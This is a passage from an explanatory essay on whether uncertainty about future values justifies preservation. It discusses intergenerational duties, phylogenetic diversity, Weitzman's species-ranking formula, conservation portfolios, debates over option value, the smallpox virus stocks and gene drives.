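The calculation that favours the reservoir has a technical weakness, because it compares a 9 under one taste with an average over two. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that existing accounts of such choices can't separate people's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. Suppose the town thought taste 1 had only a one in four chance, but that a wetland would then be worth 20. Under taste 2, the wetland would be worth 1.33 and the reservoir 6. The averages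 are still 6 for the wetland, 4.5 for the reservoir and 9.5 for keeping both possible, so this town would choose as the first one did, as long as it can't influence tastes. But if building makes taste 2 certain, the reservoir now scores 6 instead of 9, and the town should pay to keep both possible. Whether to build or wait therefore depends on a difference that the town's earlier choices could never have revealed. Sadowski's remedy is to observe how a person's choices among menus vary with information. That may work for a living person, but we can't observe the choices of people who don't exist yet.

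Westeren also doubts that people adapt as reliably as the objection requires. Under repressive regimes, many people go on valuing ways of life that the government has banned, and often suffer greatly for it. This is only modest evidence about a lost marsh, because dissidents usually know what the regime took from them and can hope to get it back, while a marsh that disappeared three generations ago may have no one left to defend it. Westeren considers the point about hope and replies that if people simply adapted to whatever remained, even massive losses would not matter, which is absurd. This reply appeals to intuition, and Westeren leaves open the empirical question of how reliably people adapt.

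Still, a little doubt is enough to change the result in the example. If there is a 90% chance that building the reservoir will produce taste 2, and a 10% chance that people will want the marsh anyway, the reservoir scores 8.1 and the town should keep both possible. Building is the better choice only if the town is more than 94% sure that it will change people's tastes. If keeping both possible lowered the score by 2 instead of 1, 84% would be enough. Doubt about adaptation is therefore a reason to keep the marsh possible only while doing so lowers the score fairly little.

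People who believe some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them have another answer. Westeren notes that later generations might discover that something had been valuable all along. On this view, the contented sailors may be mistaken about what they have lost. People who think value depends entirely on preferences can't give this answer.

### Duties that don't depend on predicting tastes

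Several writers ask what the present generation must leave later people, instead of trying to measure how satisfied those people will be. The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed a principle of conserving options in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*. Each generation should conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that it doesn't unduly restrict later generations' options for solving their problems and satisfying their own values. She wanted principles that don't require anyone to predict those values. Under her principle, the town still has a reason to keep the marsh even if its children would learn to love the lake.

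But Brown Weiss didn't forbid every loss, so somebody has to decide which restrictions are undue. Draining one of twenty similar marshes in the county would restrict later people very little, and much less than draining the last one. Between those cases, the answer depends on how similar the marshes are and whether the differences matter.

The political philosopher Brian Barry held that later people should have the opportunity to live good lives by their own conception and also by ours. The second requirement rules out a world of astroturf, plastic trees and electronic birds, however happy its inhabitants, because they would have lost the chance to live among real grass, trees and birds. Barry thought that something horrible would have happened to human beings who didn't miss them. But this requirement also makes the standard depend on present opinions, and present people disagree. One resident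 may think a good life needs wild places, while another thinks it needs a secure water supply and somewhere to sail. We can't use Barry's test to choose between them until somebody says whose conception counts.

Bryan Norton, an environmental philosopher, objected to comparing the welfare of different generations because doing so requires forecasts that nobody can make. He argued that the present generation should instead keep a range of important opportunities open, and that each community should work out through public discussion which features of its landscape provide them. Norton acknowledges that this requires judgement, and his approach lets people revise their list as they learn. But the people who will inherit the landscape can't take part in the discussion. Shifting baselines are a particular problem, since a community that has already forgotten its marshes is unlikely to list them.

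Westeren begins with what a person needs to be autonomous, meaning at least partly the author of her own life. She needs options for pursuing her idea of a good life, and she must be able to form that idea without others deciding it for her. Both needs give her rights that the town could violate. Draining the marsh takes away an option. Building the reservoir to make people content with it also interferes with how they come to value things, and the calculation counts that interference as a benefit.

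However, it is not obvious who would be wronged. Large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living beside the reservoir might never have existed if the town had kept the marsh. They can't complain that building it left them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Westeren deals with it by attaching the rights to a position, such as living in that valley a century from now, and to whoever comes to occupy it. Present people hold these rights in trust, much as parents do for a child too young to use them.

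Westeren derives five tests for decisions that affect later people:

- They should have what they need to meet their basic needs.
- Each person should have enough meaningful options.
- The options should be varied enough for people with different ideas of a good life.
- Nobody should try to determine what later people will value.
- Choices about what to preserve should steer them towards present values as little as possible.

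A town fails the fourth test if it builds the reservoir in order to produce reservoir lovers, or protects the wetland in order to produce wetland lovers. Westeren disagrees with Sagoff about the wetland case. A town that builds because its people need drinking water may well pass, even if tastes change as a result. Westeren accepts that every generation shapes the values of the next, and objects mainly to doing it deliberately. A weakness of judging by intentions is that the town's descendants lose just as much if it drains the marsh out of carelessness as they would if it did so on purpose.

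To balance these tests, Westeren proposes the Trusteeship Principle, under which the present generation should make the worst-off generation as autonomous as possible, unless doing so would excessively reduce the present generation's own autonomy. A rule that protected only basic needs would permit a life like that of a man in a story by the philosopher Joseph Raz, who is trapped in a pit with enough to eat and can make only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. A rule that set no limit on sacrifice might require the present generation to live like that to help some distant generation through a disaster. But Westeren lets the present generation, as trustee, decide how much sacrifice is excessive. Westeren suggests appointing officials to speak for later people, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, and argues that they would almost certainly need more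 than advisory powers.

The philosopher John O'Neill doubts that anyone can provide for future people beyond their basic needs without relying on a view of the good life. He argues that people preserve an ancient woodland because they think it is valuable, not so that their descendants can choose between keeping it and pulping it. Westeren replies that there is another reason to keep it, which doesn't depend on what present people value. Tastes will probably keep changing and differing from person to person, so a varied inheritance is more likely to contain what future people turn out to want. Present people can't avoid choosing what to leave, and Westeren thinks a diverse range may be the most neutral choice.

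This reply explains why variety matters, but present people still have to decide what counts as variety. Westeren suggests keeping things that differ in the properties people might value them for, such as being beautiful or awe-inspiring. If the town's list of these properties covers fresh water, open views and birds, the marsh and a well-managed lake will look much alike, and the town can drain the marsh without losing much variety. If the list also includes land that nobody has engineered, the marsh may be the only place in the valley that qualifies.

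## What should be kept when not everything can be?

A town that wants to leave a varied inheritance can list the qualities people value, but the list may omit the one that later people care about most. Planners who protect species have the same problem on a larger scale. They can't save all the million or so species at risk, and they don't know which traits will matter. Some philosophers doubt that unknown value is a reason to keep anything. Planners who accept it as a reason must still choose, and many biologists advise them to save species that differ from one another as much as possible.

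Saving species from different groups makes sense because related species tend to share traits. Suppose there are 100 species in ten groups of close relatives, ten to a group, and a planner can save only ten species. One trait will prove valuable, but she doesn't know which. If every member of some group has it, much as most yews contain taxol, saving one species from each group is certain to keep it, while saving one whole group has only a 10% chance. If a single species has the trait, her chance is 10% whichever ten she saves. In this example, spreading her choices is never worse, and it is much better when relatives share the trait.

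### Measuring variety by ancestry

Real species don't come in tidy groups, so biologists needed a way to measure how varied a set is without listing its traits. In 1992, Daniel Faith of the Australian Museum proposed phylogenetic diversity (PD), the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree. IPBES now tracks this measure. Faith's version also counts the branches that connect the species to the root of the tree. He first measured length by the number of traits that had changed along a branch, but biologists now often use genetic change or time.

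In a hypothetical evolutionary tree of three species, A and B shared a branch for 7 million years before splitting 3 million years ago. C has been on its own branch for all 10 million years.

PD(A, B) = 7 + 3 + 3 = 13

PD(A, C) = 7 + 3 + 10 = 20

A planner who can save two species should therefore save C and either one of the others. All three together score 23. If only A dies out, the score falls by 3, because B still carries the history they shared. If A and B both die out, it falls by 13, because that shared history is lost too. How much a species adds to the score depends on which of its relatives survive.

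Some biologists leave out the root, as Tucker, Aze and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the utility of conserving evolutionary history*. A and B would then score only 6, but A and C would still score 20 because the path between them passes through the root. Faith's version is more common.

PD was always a means to something else. Cardillo (2023), in *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, a critical review, describes Faith's real target as feature diversity. The link is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose one new feature appears every million years on each branch, and all later species on that branch inherit it. A and B then have 13 features between them, and A and C have 20. If one of the 23 features on the tree will prove valuable, and each is equally likely to be the one, saving A and B keeps it with a probability of 57%, and saving A and C with a probability of 87%. (By inference,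 this resembles the way some AI researchers score an agent's options against randomly drawn goals.)

The model assumes that features appear at a steady rate and that species never lose them, but evolution is less regular. The same feature can also appear more than once. The Albany pitcher plant of Australia, the only member of its family, evolved to eat insects independently of other insect-eating plants. PD counts its long branch in full, whether or not a planner thinks another kind of insect-eating plant adds much.

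### Noah's ranking

A tree doesn't show what it costs to save a species, or whether the money would help. Noah had no need to ask, as the law article *Playing Noah* points out, because God told him to take every kind of animal. The economist Martin Weitzman imagined an ark with too little room. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, looked for a way to rank species that would preserve as much as possible on a limited budget. He arrived at the formula

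R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is a species' distinctiveness, U is its direct value to people, ΔP is how much a project would raise its chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. The species with the highest R get priority. In these invented examples, costs are in millions of dollars.

| Species | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 3 | 9 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Lungfish | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
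| Shrub | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The shrub ranks first because helping it is so cheap, although it is neither distinctive nor popular. A budget of $700,000 would pay for the shrub and lungfish projects, or for only about a third of the bear's.

Weitzman deliberately kept D and U separate. In *What to Preserve?* (1993), he observed that people who invoke diversity to defend the whooping crane often really mean that it is beautiful or majestic. He counted those qualities as direct benefits, and used diversity to mean how different the species in a collection are from one another. For a planner who is unsure what will be valuable, U covers the uses and pleasures she already knows about, and D can stand in for the ones she doesn't. This use of D is an inference from Faith's reasoning about features, since Weitzman's formula doesn't require any particular reason for caring about distinctiveness.

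She then has to put D and U on one scale, though D might be in millions of years and U might come from a survey of what people would pay. The biology doesn't determine the right exchange rate between them. If she triples every U score, which amounts to choosing a different rate, the bear rises to 1.5 and overtakes the lungfish at 1.3.

The ranking is also approximate. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) describes it as optimal to the second order, so a planner can rely on it when projects change the chances of survival only a little. Larger projects change each other's value. On the three-species tree, A's distinctiveness is 3 if B is certain to survive, 10 if B is certain to die out, and 6.5 if B has an even chance of surviving. Rescuing B therefore lowers the value of rescuing A, but the formula uses one fixed D for each species. The formula also has no term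 for species that depend on each other, such as a plant and its only pollinator.

In *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman (1998) found that actual American spending on endangered species tracked an animal's size, and whether it was a mammal or a bird, more closely than its distinctiveness or the danger it was in. This can be rational, since people who love bears benefit from saving them, and U includes that benefit. But size is poor evidence of undiscovered uses, so the pattern is hard to defend as a way of keeping options open.

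Phylogenetic diversity (PD) has also had little effect on conservation practice since. Tucker and colleagues found that it had mostly stayed in academic journals, with the notable exception of the EDGE of Existence programme at the Zoological Society of London, which gives priority to species that are both evolutionarily distinctive and close to extinction.

### Does ancestry predict traits?

For decades biologists used phylogenetic diversity (PD) to choose species, assuming without checking that it did better than choosing at random. In *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption, which they called the "phylogenetic gambit", on 4,616 mammals, 9,993 birds and 1,536 tropical fish.

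They placed species in a space whose dimensions came from their traits, which for birds and mammals were diet, body mass, active hours and feeding height. The more volume a set of species enclosed, the more varied its traits. They then took a pool of species, such as a family or all the birds in one 200-kilometre square, and chose subsets in three ways: by maximising PD, at random, and by maximising the trait volume directly. They scored PD by how far it got from the random result towards the best possible one.

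On average, the set chosen for phylogenetic diversity (PD) closed 18% of the gap in volume between a random set and the best possible set. Mazel and colleagues call this an 18% gain over random choice, but their formula gives the share of the gap closed. If a random set enclosed a volume of 60 and the best set 100, the PD set would enclose about 67, which is 12% more than the random set.

PD did better than random choice on average in 88% of the pools. But the planner chooses only once. When Mazel and colleagues compared individual sets, the PD set had more trait variety than the random one 64% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50%, so PD gave a real but modest advantage.

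Some of the failures had an identifiable cause. In the Sahara, the cheetah lives alongside a small desert cat that is a fairly close relative but has very different habits. A planner who maximises PD will usually keep only one of them. If A on the three-species tree were the cheetah and B the desert cat, saving either one with C would score 20, but losing the cheetah removes a large part of the range of traits. New Guinea has the opposite problem. Many of its bats separated long ago but still live in much the same way, so a PD set includes them all, which adds little to the range of traits.

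Mazel and colleagues found that how well PD performed was only weakly related to whether close relatives in a group tend to share traits. Biologists had often assumed that this test was enough to tell planners in advance when to trust the method.

Owen, Gumbs and colleagues, including Faith and staff of the EDGE programme, objected in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* (2019) that the test had measured the wrong thing. They argued that a handful of ecological traits is only a small part of feature diversity, and that the unfamiliar parts are the reason for using PD at all. Nobody could have predicted from diet or body mass that a funnel-web spider's venom would lead researchers to a possible treatment for brain damage after strokes, or that a substance in the milk of the Tasmanian devil would fight bacteria that resist antibiotics.

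Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2019) replied to Owen and colleagues, agreeing that other traits needed testing but saying that scientists must check a hypothesis against data, not anecdotes. The anecdotes show that animals have surprising uses, but not that maximising PD would keep more of those uses than picking species at random, which would also keep some.

Each side has a point. Tucker and colleagues report simulations in which PD became a better stand-in as more traits were counted, so a test of four traits may make it look worse than it is. But this held when traits evolved in a simple way, and the link weakened in more complicated simulations. Cardillo worries that if feature diversity includes every unknown trait, defenders of PD can dismiss any test for leaving something out. He also notes that PD depends on how biologists reconstruct the tree. In the few studies that have checked,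 routine choices of method substantially changed which places ranked highest.

### Does it predict uses?

Biologists can count uses instead of traits. Forest, Grenyer and colleagues (2007) did so for the Cape of South Africa, a region with exceptionally many plant species, in *Preserving the evolutionary potential of floras in biodiversity hotspots*. They first showed that the places with the most plant species did not always have the most PD. A hillside covered in close relatives can have many species but a fairly low PD. The heath genus *Erica*, for example, has 851 species, many of which grow only in the Cape, according to *Spatial decoupling of taxon richness, phylogenetic diversity and threat status*.

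Forest and colleagues then used a database of medicinal and economic plants and concluded that protecting PD was the best way to preserve feature diversity in the Cape. Tucker and colleagues explain the result by noting that plants with the same use tend to be related, while different uses are found on different branches of the tree. A planner who spreads her choices across the tree therefore gets more uses, as in the example of the ten groups.

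Molina-Venegas, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum levels of global phylogenetic diversity efficiently capture plant services for humankind*, repeated the test for the whole world. They took all 13,489 genera of ferns, conifers, flowering plants and their relatives, and sorted the uses listed in a standard botanical reference book into 28 categories, including timber, medicine, dyes and poisons, which produced 9,478 records. A third of the genera had at least one use. The set with the highest PD included 4% to 46% more records than random sets did, whether they kept a tenth of the genera or nine-tenths. The gains were generally larger for less common uses, and the result held separately in six continental groupings.

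Rubber was the exception because the plants that yield it sit close together on the evolutionary tree, so a planner who spreads her choices across the tree keeps fewer of them. At a sample of 20% of genera, the PD set had 61% fewer rubber plants than random choice. How much this matters depends on what the planner wants. One good kind of rubber tree may be enough to supply the world, but a grower worried about disease would want several.

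In the same study, random choice also kept at least one plant in all 28 categories at most sample sizes, missing a category only in a few cases when it kept 10% or 20% of genera. If the aim is just to have some source of each broad kind of use, choosing at random does nearly as well as PD. But the categories are very broad. "Medicine" is a single category, so a planner who kept willow for aspirin would have covered it even after losing every yew.

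### Known uses and unknown ones

These studies tested PD against uses people have already found. Success there is only indirect evidence that PD works for undiscovered uses, which are what a planner keeping species for their unknown value cares about. Molina-Venegas and colleagues give one reason for caution. People tend to use plants that are conspicuous and close at hand, and different cultures had different plants to choose from, so people on separate continents may have met the same need with plants from separate branches of the tree. That would spread the known uses widely across the tree and make PD look more successful, even if many other plants would have served as well.

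Tucker and colleagues broke the case for conserving evolutionary history into six claims and reviewed the evidence for each.

| Claim | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| More evolutionary history means more varied traits | True on average, but the strength of the link varies widely |
| Varied traits keep ecosystems working | Usually, though most studies cover plants and simplified systems |
| People prefer varied or distinctive nature | Too little evidence to judge |
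| Variety preserves future options | Depends on whether present benefits predict future ones |
| Variety lowers the risk of extinction | Few direct tests, and varied sets may include more vulnerable species |
| Variety helps life to go on evolving | Too little evidence, and some distinctive lineages may be dying out anyway |

They concluded that after 25 years of research the evidence was still fragile. The fourth claim matters most here. It is true only if more varied sets of species bring more benefits now, for which the plant studies are decent evidence, and if the same holds for benefits that nobody has discovered. To accept the second condition, planners have to treat the present as a guide to the future.

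Unknown traits can also be harmful. A distinctive species may turn out to be an invasive weed or a source of disease. If planners know nothing about a trait, they have no more reason to expect a benefit than a cost. Tucker and colleagues think readers should be suspicious of an argument that counts only the possible benefits. The plant records don't settle this, because they include no similar count of harms.

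A proper test would measure the variety of a group of species today and record the benefits over many decades. An easier one would take the uses that botanists had recorded by 1950, choose the sets of plants with the highest PD, and count how many of the uses found since then they contain. That test would be biased, because chemists often start with the relatives of plants that already work, as Potier did with the English yew. New uses would then turn up in plants related to those with known uses, making a spread of choices seem less valuable than it is.

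### Portfolios

Investors also choose collections under uncertainty. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz showed that an investor should judge a share by how it affects the risk and return of her whole portfolio. Two shares that rise and fall together protect her less than two that don't. Brister, Rohwer and Weber (2026), in *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation*, describe how planners have borrowed the method. Some have chosen spruce seeds to suit a range of possible climates. Others have divided money between regions of the Prairie Pothole wetlands in the United States, where a change in climate could improve habitat in one region and damage it in another.

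Suppose a wetland in the north will be worth 10 if the climate turns wet and nothing if it turns dry, while one in the south will be worth nothing if it turns wet and 8 if it turns dry. The two climates are equally likely. A planner who spends everything in the north gets 10 or nothing, an average of 5. If she splits the money evenly, she gets 5 or 4, an average of 4.5. Splitting lowers her average by 0.5 but removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

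This calculation needs more knowledge than PD does, because she has to know what each site will be worth in each climate, on a single scale. A portfolio designed this way protects her against surprises in the weather but not against a change in what people want. If the scores count ducks and people later care about orchids instead, both wetlands may lose their value at once.

Brister and colleagues reject the single scale and defend value pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of value that can't be reduced to one. A garden can be beautiful but have little life of its own, and an ecosystem full of introduced species can be diverse but look nothing like what was there before. They argue that pluralists have an ethical reason to prefer portfolios, because a varied collection can satisfy more of these values. They also think people may have overlooked some valuable properties.

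In their idealised example, one type of site supports values A, B, C and D, and another supports A, B, E and F. Planners who look for the single best plan would pick one type and lose either C and D or E and F. Planners with a portfolio would invest in both types and try more than one treatment, in case one fails.

Suppose the planner in the example can afford only two sites, and each has a 50% chance of surviving. With two sites of the first type, she has a 75% chance of keeping each of A, B, C and D, and expects to keep 3 of the 6 values. With one site of each type, she has a 75% chance of keeping each of A and B and a 50% chance of keeping each of the others, and expects to keep 3.5. This mixed portfolio is better if the values count equally. But if C and D each matter more than twice as much as E and F, she should buy two sites of the first type. Brister and colleagues would deny that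 anyone can supply such weights, and they leave communities to settle these conflicts in practice. Without weights, the planner can't add up the values to show that the mixed portfolio is better. She can say only that the other plan is certain to lose E and F.

Planners can also lose species that everyone meant to protect if each region chooses its own portfolio. Owen and colleagues imagined 141 coral reef regions, each saving the threatened *Acropora* corals that would add most to its own PD. Even if each region could save fewer than ten species, at least one region would choose 72 of the 94 threatened species. The other 22 ranked too low in every region to be chosen unless regions could save more. No region would choose *Acropora plumosa* unless each could save 57 species.

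## Is ignorance of a thing's value a reason to keep it?

A planner who regrets losing *Acropora plumosa* assumes that the coral was worth saving, although nobody knows what it is good for. Several philosophers reject that assumption because they think conservationists treat their ignorance as evidence of value.

### The ignorance argument

In his 1986 essay "Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism", the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober objected to what he called the "ignorance argument", the claim that we should save species because we don't know what they may be worth. Sober replied that if we know nothing about what an extinction will bring, it may do good as easily as harm, so someone with no idea of a thing's value has no reason to prefer keeping it to losing it. According to a student summary from Oxford University Press, he found several common environmentalist arguments lacking,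 including this one, but didn't think environmentalists needed a whole new ethics.

Conservationists can make a weaker claim, admitting that they know a little about a species' value but arguing that even a small chance of losing something very valuable is too much to risk. Sober answered that most of us accept such risks. An airline passenger takes a tiny chance of dying in a crash to arrive a few hours sooner than by train. If that is rational, he thought, a society may also accept a tiny chance of losing a valuable species in return for a hydroelectric plant.

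Attfield (2011) argues in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance* that arguments from the unknown value of endangered species are really arguments from probability. This seems right about most of them. In the botanical records from the previous section, a third of plant genera have at least one known use, so a planner who has never heard of a particular genus still knows something about how likely it is to be useful.

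The comparison with flying is also imperfect because a passenger risks her own life on one flight, while a government that lets a species go whenever a dam would be useful takes the same gamble many times, on behalf of people who get no say. If each of 100,000 species has a one in 50,000 chance of holding something important, losing one of them is almost certainly harmless, but losing them all would mean missing two important discoveries on average.

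Under Attfield's reply, conservationists appeal to probabilities, so they now need to say how likely a benefit is, how likely a harm is, and what else people could do with the money. Sober's original objection still succeeds against anyone who claims to know nothing at all.

### Anything might turn out to be useful

In *Theories of Biodiversity Value* (2012), the philosopher Donald Maier compares a species of unknown value to the junk in his garage. He will surely find some use for the junk if he waits long enough, but he thinks that is a poor excuse for not clearing the garage and using the space. He made a similar point in a 2018 essay, arguing that anything is potentially beneficial. If so, possible usefulness would be as much a reason to keep junk as to keep a species.

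A toaster can be replaced, unlike a species. We could limit the argument for keeping things of unknown value to those that can't be replaced, but it would still cover dying languages, old recipes and every letter anyone has written. That gives us a weak reason to keep an enormous number of things, and no way to choose among them when they compete.

Maier points out that investments can also bring unexpected benefits or lead to opportunities nobody could have foreseen. A new road, for example, may bring a town a university. Some chances to build come only once, when the money and political will coincide, so a decision not to build may be as permanent in practice as a decision to build. An economist who credits a forest with unknown benefits should do the same for the road that would replace it.

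He illustrates the problem for the older, stricter sense of option value using four possible outcomes of a conservation project. The figures measure how much better or worse off a consumer would be with the project than without it.

| What happens | Chance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Development would have paid very well | 20% | −700 |
| Development would have done slightly better | 40% | −10 |
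| People find they love living among the wildlife | 40% | 360 |
| A plant yields a cure for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The average outcome is about zero. A cautious person might pay extra to be sure of the project because she might turn out to love the wildlife. Or she might demand payment to accept it because of the one in five chance of losing 700. Maier concludes that risk aversion doesn't settle even whether the option value is positive or negative. The cure, the sort of benefit conservationists usually mention, adds only 0.1 to the average. A cure a hundred times more valuable would add 10.

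He also cites a 1970 theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, which shows that the extra amount people would pay to avoid a risk shrinks towards zero as more people share it. The theorem applies to risks that can be divided, such as the loss on a failed bridge shared by a million taxpayers. It seems less relevant to the loss of a cure, because each patient who needs the drug goes without it, however many others do too.

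Quasi-option value doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, and Maier counts that in its favour, but he objects that nobody has explained when the waiting should end. In the two-period model, the economist decides when period two begins. A real planner whose research has found nothing after ten years is in much the same position as at the start, so whatever justified the first delay seems to justify another. He thinks this reasoning could excuse putting off a decision forever, which would be a serious mistake when, say, poor farmers could be growing food on the land.

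This is a fair warning about how people use the idea, but a planner can estimate how promising further research is. If the first ten years covered the plants most likely to be useful and found nothing, the next ten are less likely to succeed, so waiting is worth less. Eventually it will be worth less than developing. The rule for stopping therefore comes from her probabilities, and without them she can't use the model to decide when to stop or whether to wait at all.

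### Is an option a benefit already?

Daniel Faith, who devised phylogenetic diversity, answered Maier's 2018 essay in the journal Ambio. In *Biodiversity's option value*, Faith (2018) argued that variety benefits people now by maintaining their options, even if it never produces a drug.

People make a similar argument about insurance. A household whose house never burns down still benefits from being insured, because its members sleep better and can take risks they would otherwise have avoided. If variety among species works the same way, its value doesn't depend on which species prove useful.

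Maier replied that this definition was new and contradicted what Faith had written for decades. As recently as 2017, Faith had described option value as variation's value in potentially providing unanticipated future benefits. Everyone else also uses the term for benefits people may enjoy later, and economists already have other categories for benefits people enjoy today. Maier thought that redefining an idea about the future as one about the present could not defend it.

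He was right about the quotations, but the two descriptions are compatible. A varied set of species can be worth something now because of what it may provide later, just as Kreps's diner values a longer menu when she books the table because of the meals it might allow.

This gives Faith less support than he needs, though. A lottery ticket's present worth depends on its chance of winning and on the size of the prize. Calling the option a current benefit changes when the benefit occurs but doesn't show how large it is. People may also enjoy the feeling of security, which would be a separate present benefit. But they would have to know about the variety to enjoy it, and most people have never heard of most species.

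Faith also pointed to a history of concern about narrowing people's choices, from a scientific meeting in 1974 to Pope Francis. Maier answered that being concerned about something isn't evidence that it deserves concern. Slaveholders were concerned that freeing their slaves would leave them fewer choices for producing crops, but this was no reason to keep slavery. The comparison is harsh, but it rightly shows that an option can be valuable to someone even if nobody ought to have it.

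### Spare species

Much of the dispute is about species that nobody strictly needs, because others do the same job. The philosopher Erik Persson argues that being replaceable gives a species a value of its own. *Option Value, Substitutable Species, and Ecosystem Services* (Persson 2016) defines option value as the value a thing has because it provides another way of promoting something else that is valuable. When overfishing made cod scarce, many shoppers switched to other fish. Persson concludes that we were lucky to have the other fish, rather than that cod didn't matter much.

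He accepts that a replaceable species can't be worth as much as an irreplaceable one that does the same job. But he thinks a replaceable species will often be worth more than the project that threatens it. He also suggests that we shouldn't grade options by how good they are now, because a poor substitute may become the best one if the climate changes.

The value of a spare depends on how many others there are. Suppose each fish stock has a 10% chance of collapsing, independently of the others. A country with two stocks has a 1% chance of losing both, and giving one up raises that to 10%. A country with five stocks has a one in 100,000 chance of losing them all, and giving one up raises that only to one in 10,000. The fifth stock therefore adds far less protection than the second. Spares also protect a country less if they are likely to fail together.

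Persson cites an estimate that 20% to 50% of the species in an ecosystem can disappear before the loss threatens the system. This suggests that an ecosystem has many spare species, so any one of them matters little to how it functions. But it also means that people could use up all the spares before they noticed a problem.

The option value of any species has to be weighed against that of money, because projects that destroy species usually make money, and money can buy nearly anything. Persson calls money, in a way, the "ultimate option value". He responds by distinguishing personal from global option value. A fisherman who sells the last cod has more options than before, but everyone's money, including his, can now buy one thing fewer. Persson admits that this loss may look small beside everything else that money buys. The loss is clearest for species such as wild bees, which nobody sells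 but which pollinate many crops that people do sell.

Other writers doubt that arguments from usefulness can justify saving species in general. The ecologist Jonathan Newman and the philosophers Gary Varner and Stefan Linquist examined the usual arguments in their 2017 book *Defending Biodiversity*. They found that these arguments support keeping some species in some places, which is much less than most environmentalists want. Morrow (2022), in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, adds that a species can go extinct without changing how any particular local ecosystem works. She finds that versions of the argument based on option value or precaution do little better.

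Defenders of biodiversity can give reasons that don't rely on ignorance of a species' value. Burch-Brown and Archer's *In defence of biodiversity* (2017) treats the variety of life as one of many grounds for valuing ecosystems, partly because so many people find it wondrous. That reason doesn't depend on later discoveries, but it reflects what people value now, and a later generation may not share those values.

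### Options that can do harm

Tucker and colleagues note that writers disagree about whether a species' option value includes the harm it may do in future. Maier thinks leaving harm out is indefensible. He cites an estimate that parasitic species outnumber free-living ones by four to one, so a policy of keeping as many species as possible would mostly keep parasites. He also complains that conservationists expect research to reveal new uses for species but rarely new diseases.

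Adding a possible harm to the two-period model need not weaken the case for waiting. In the earlier land example, developed land yielded 4 in period two, wild land had a 30% chance of yielding 10, and developing at once brought a bonus of 1. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that wild land harbours a disease that would cause a loss of 10. If the planner learns this in time and can get rid of the disease by clearing the land, she never suffers the loss, so preserving is still worth 5.8 and she should still wait.

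Suppose instead that the disease escapes before she finds out, and that clearing the land no longer helps. Preserving is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × (4 − 10) = 3.8. Developing now, which would destroy the disease, is worth 5, so it becomes the better choice even though the harm and its odds are the same as before.

So the case for keeping unknown things depends on being able to decline them. Kreps assumed that removing a dish never improves a menu, which is true of dishes, since nobody has to order them. A plant with a useless bark is like that. A parasite that infects people without asking is not. This also answers part of Sober's objection, because people can often leave a useless species alone but can never use an extinct one. That gives a direction that ignorance alone doesn't provide. (By inference, an AI agent that tries to keep options open would need to separate the options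 it can decline from the ones that act on their own.)

#### The smallpox stocks

Governments have faced this choice over the variola virus, which causes smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Siberia, hold the last known stocks of the virus. In 1996 the WHO's member states set June 1999 as the date for destroying the stocks, but have repeatedly postponed it.

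Those who want to keep the virus say researchers need it to test drugs and vaccines in case smallpox returns. Such research helped produce tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018. Those who want to destroy the stocks point to the risk of an escape. In 1978, after the last natural outbreak, the virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of it in a storeroom in Maryland.

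Neither side argues from ignorance, because both can describe the benefit or harm they have in mind and how it would happen. People can also choose not to use the stocks, as long as they stay contained, so the dispute is largely about how reliable the laboratories are. Maier predicted the repeated postponements, because there is always another drug or test that might justify keeping the stocks a few more years.

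Destroying the smallpox stocks may also be less final than it sounds. Scientists have published the genetic sequence of variola, the smallpox virus, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported rebuilding the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA fragments. If somebody could do the same with variola, destroying the stocks would lose less than it once would have, but it would also protect the world less than supporters of destruction hope.

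#### Removing a species by changing its genes

Biologists may soon be able to eliminate some species on purpose. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that spreads through a population because carriers pass it to more than half of their offspring. A drive that makes females sterile could in principle wipe the population out. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to eliminate caged populations of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* within about a dozen generations. Nobody has released such a drive in the wild.

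In May 2025 Gregory Kaebnick, of the Hastings Center for bioethics, and colleagues discussed in *Science* whether it could be right to deliberately drive a species extinct. They considered the mosquito, invasive rodents and the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, wild animals and sometimes people. They concluded that deliberate full extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

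The screwworm is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep every species. The harm is certain and severe, and cattle and deer have no way to refuse it. Any benefit is speculative but not quite baseless, since doctors use the maggots of a related fly to clean wounds. There are ways to prevent the harm without wiping out the species. For decades governments have released sterile males to drive the fly out of North and Central America while leaving it alive in South America. This kept any future benefit possible, but it also left a source from which the fly could return, and since 2023 it has spread back through Central America into Mexico.

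Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. A gene drive could save many of them by eliminating *Anopheles gambiae* or by making the mosquito unable to carry the parasite. The second approach would keep the mosquito and whatever depends on it, but it might still eliminate the parasite, which is also a species. Hardly anyone argues for saving the parasite, though conservationists would have to if unknown value were always reason enough to keep a species. This suggests they already accept that a large known harm outweighs a species' unknown value.

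### What one more species is worth to a drug company

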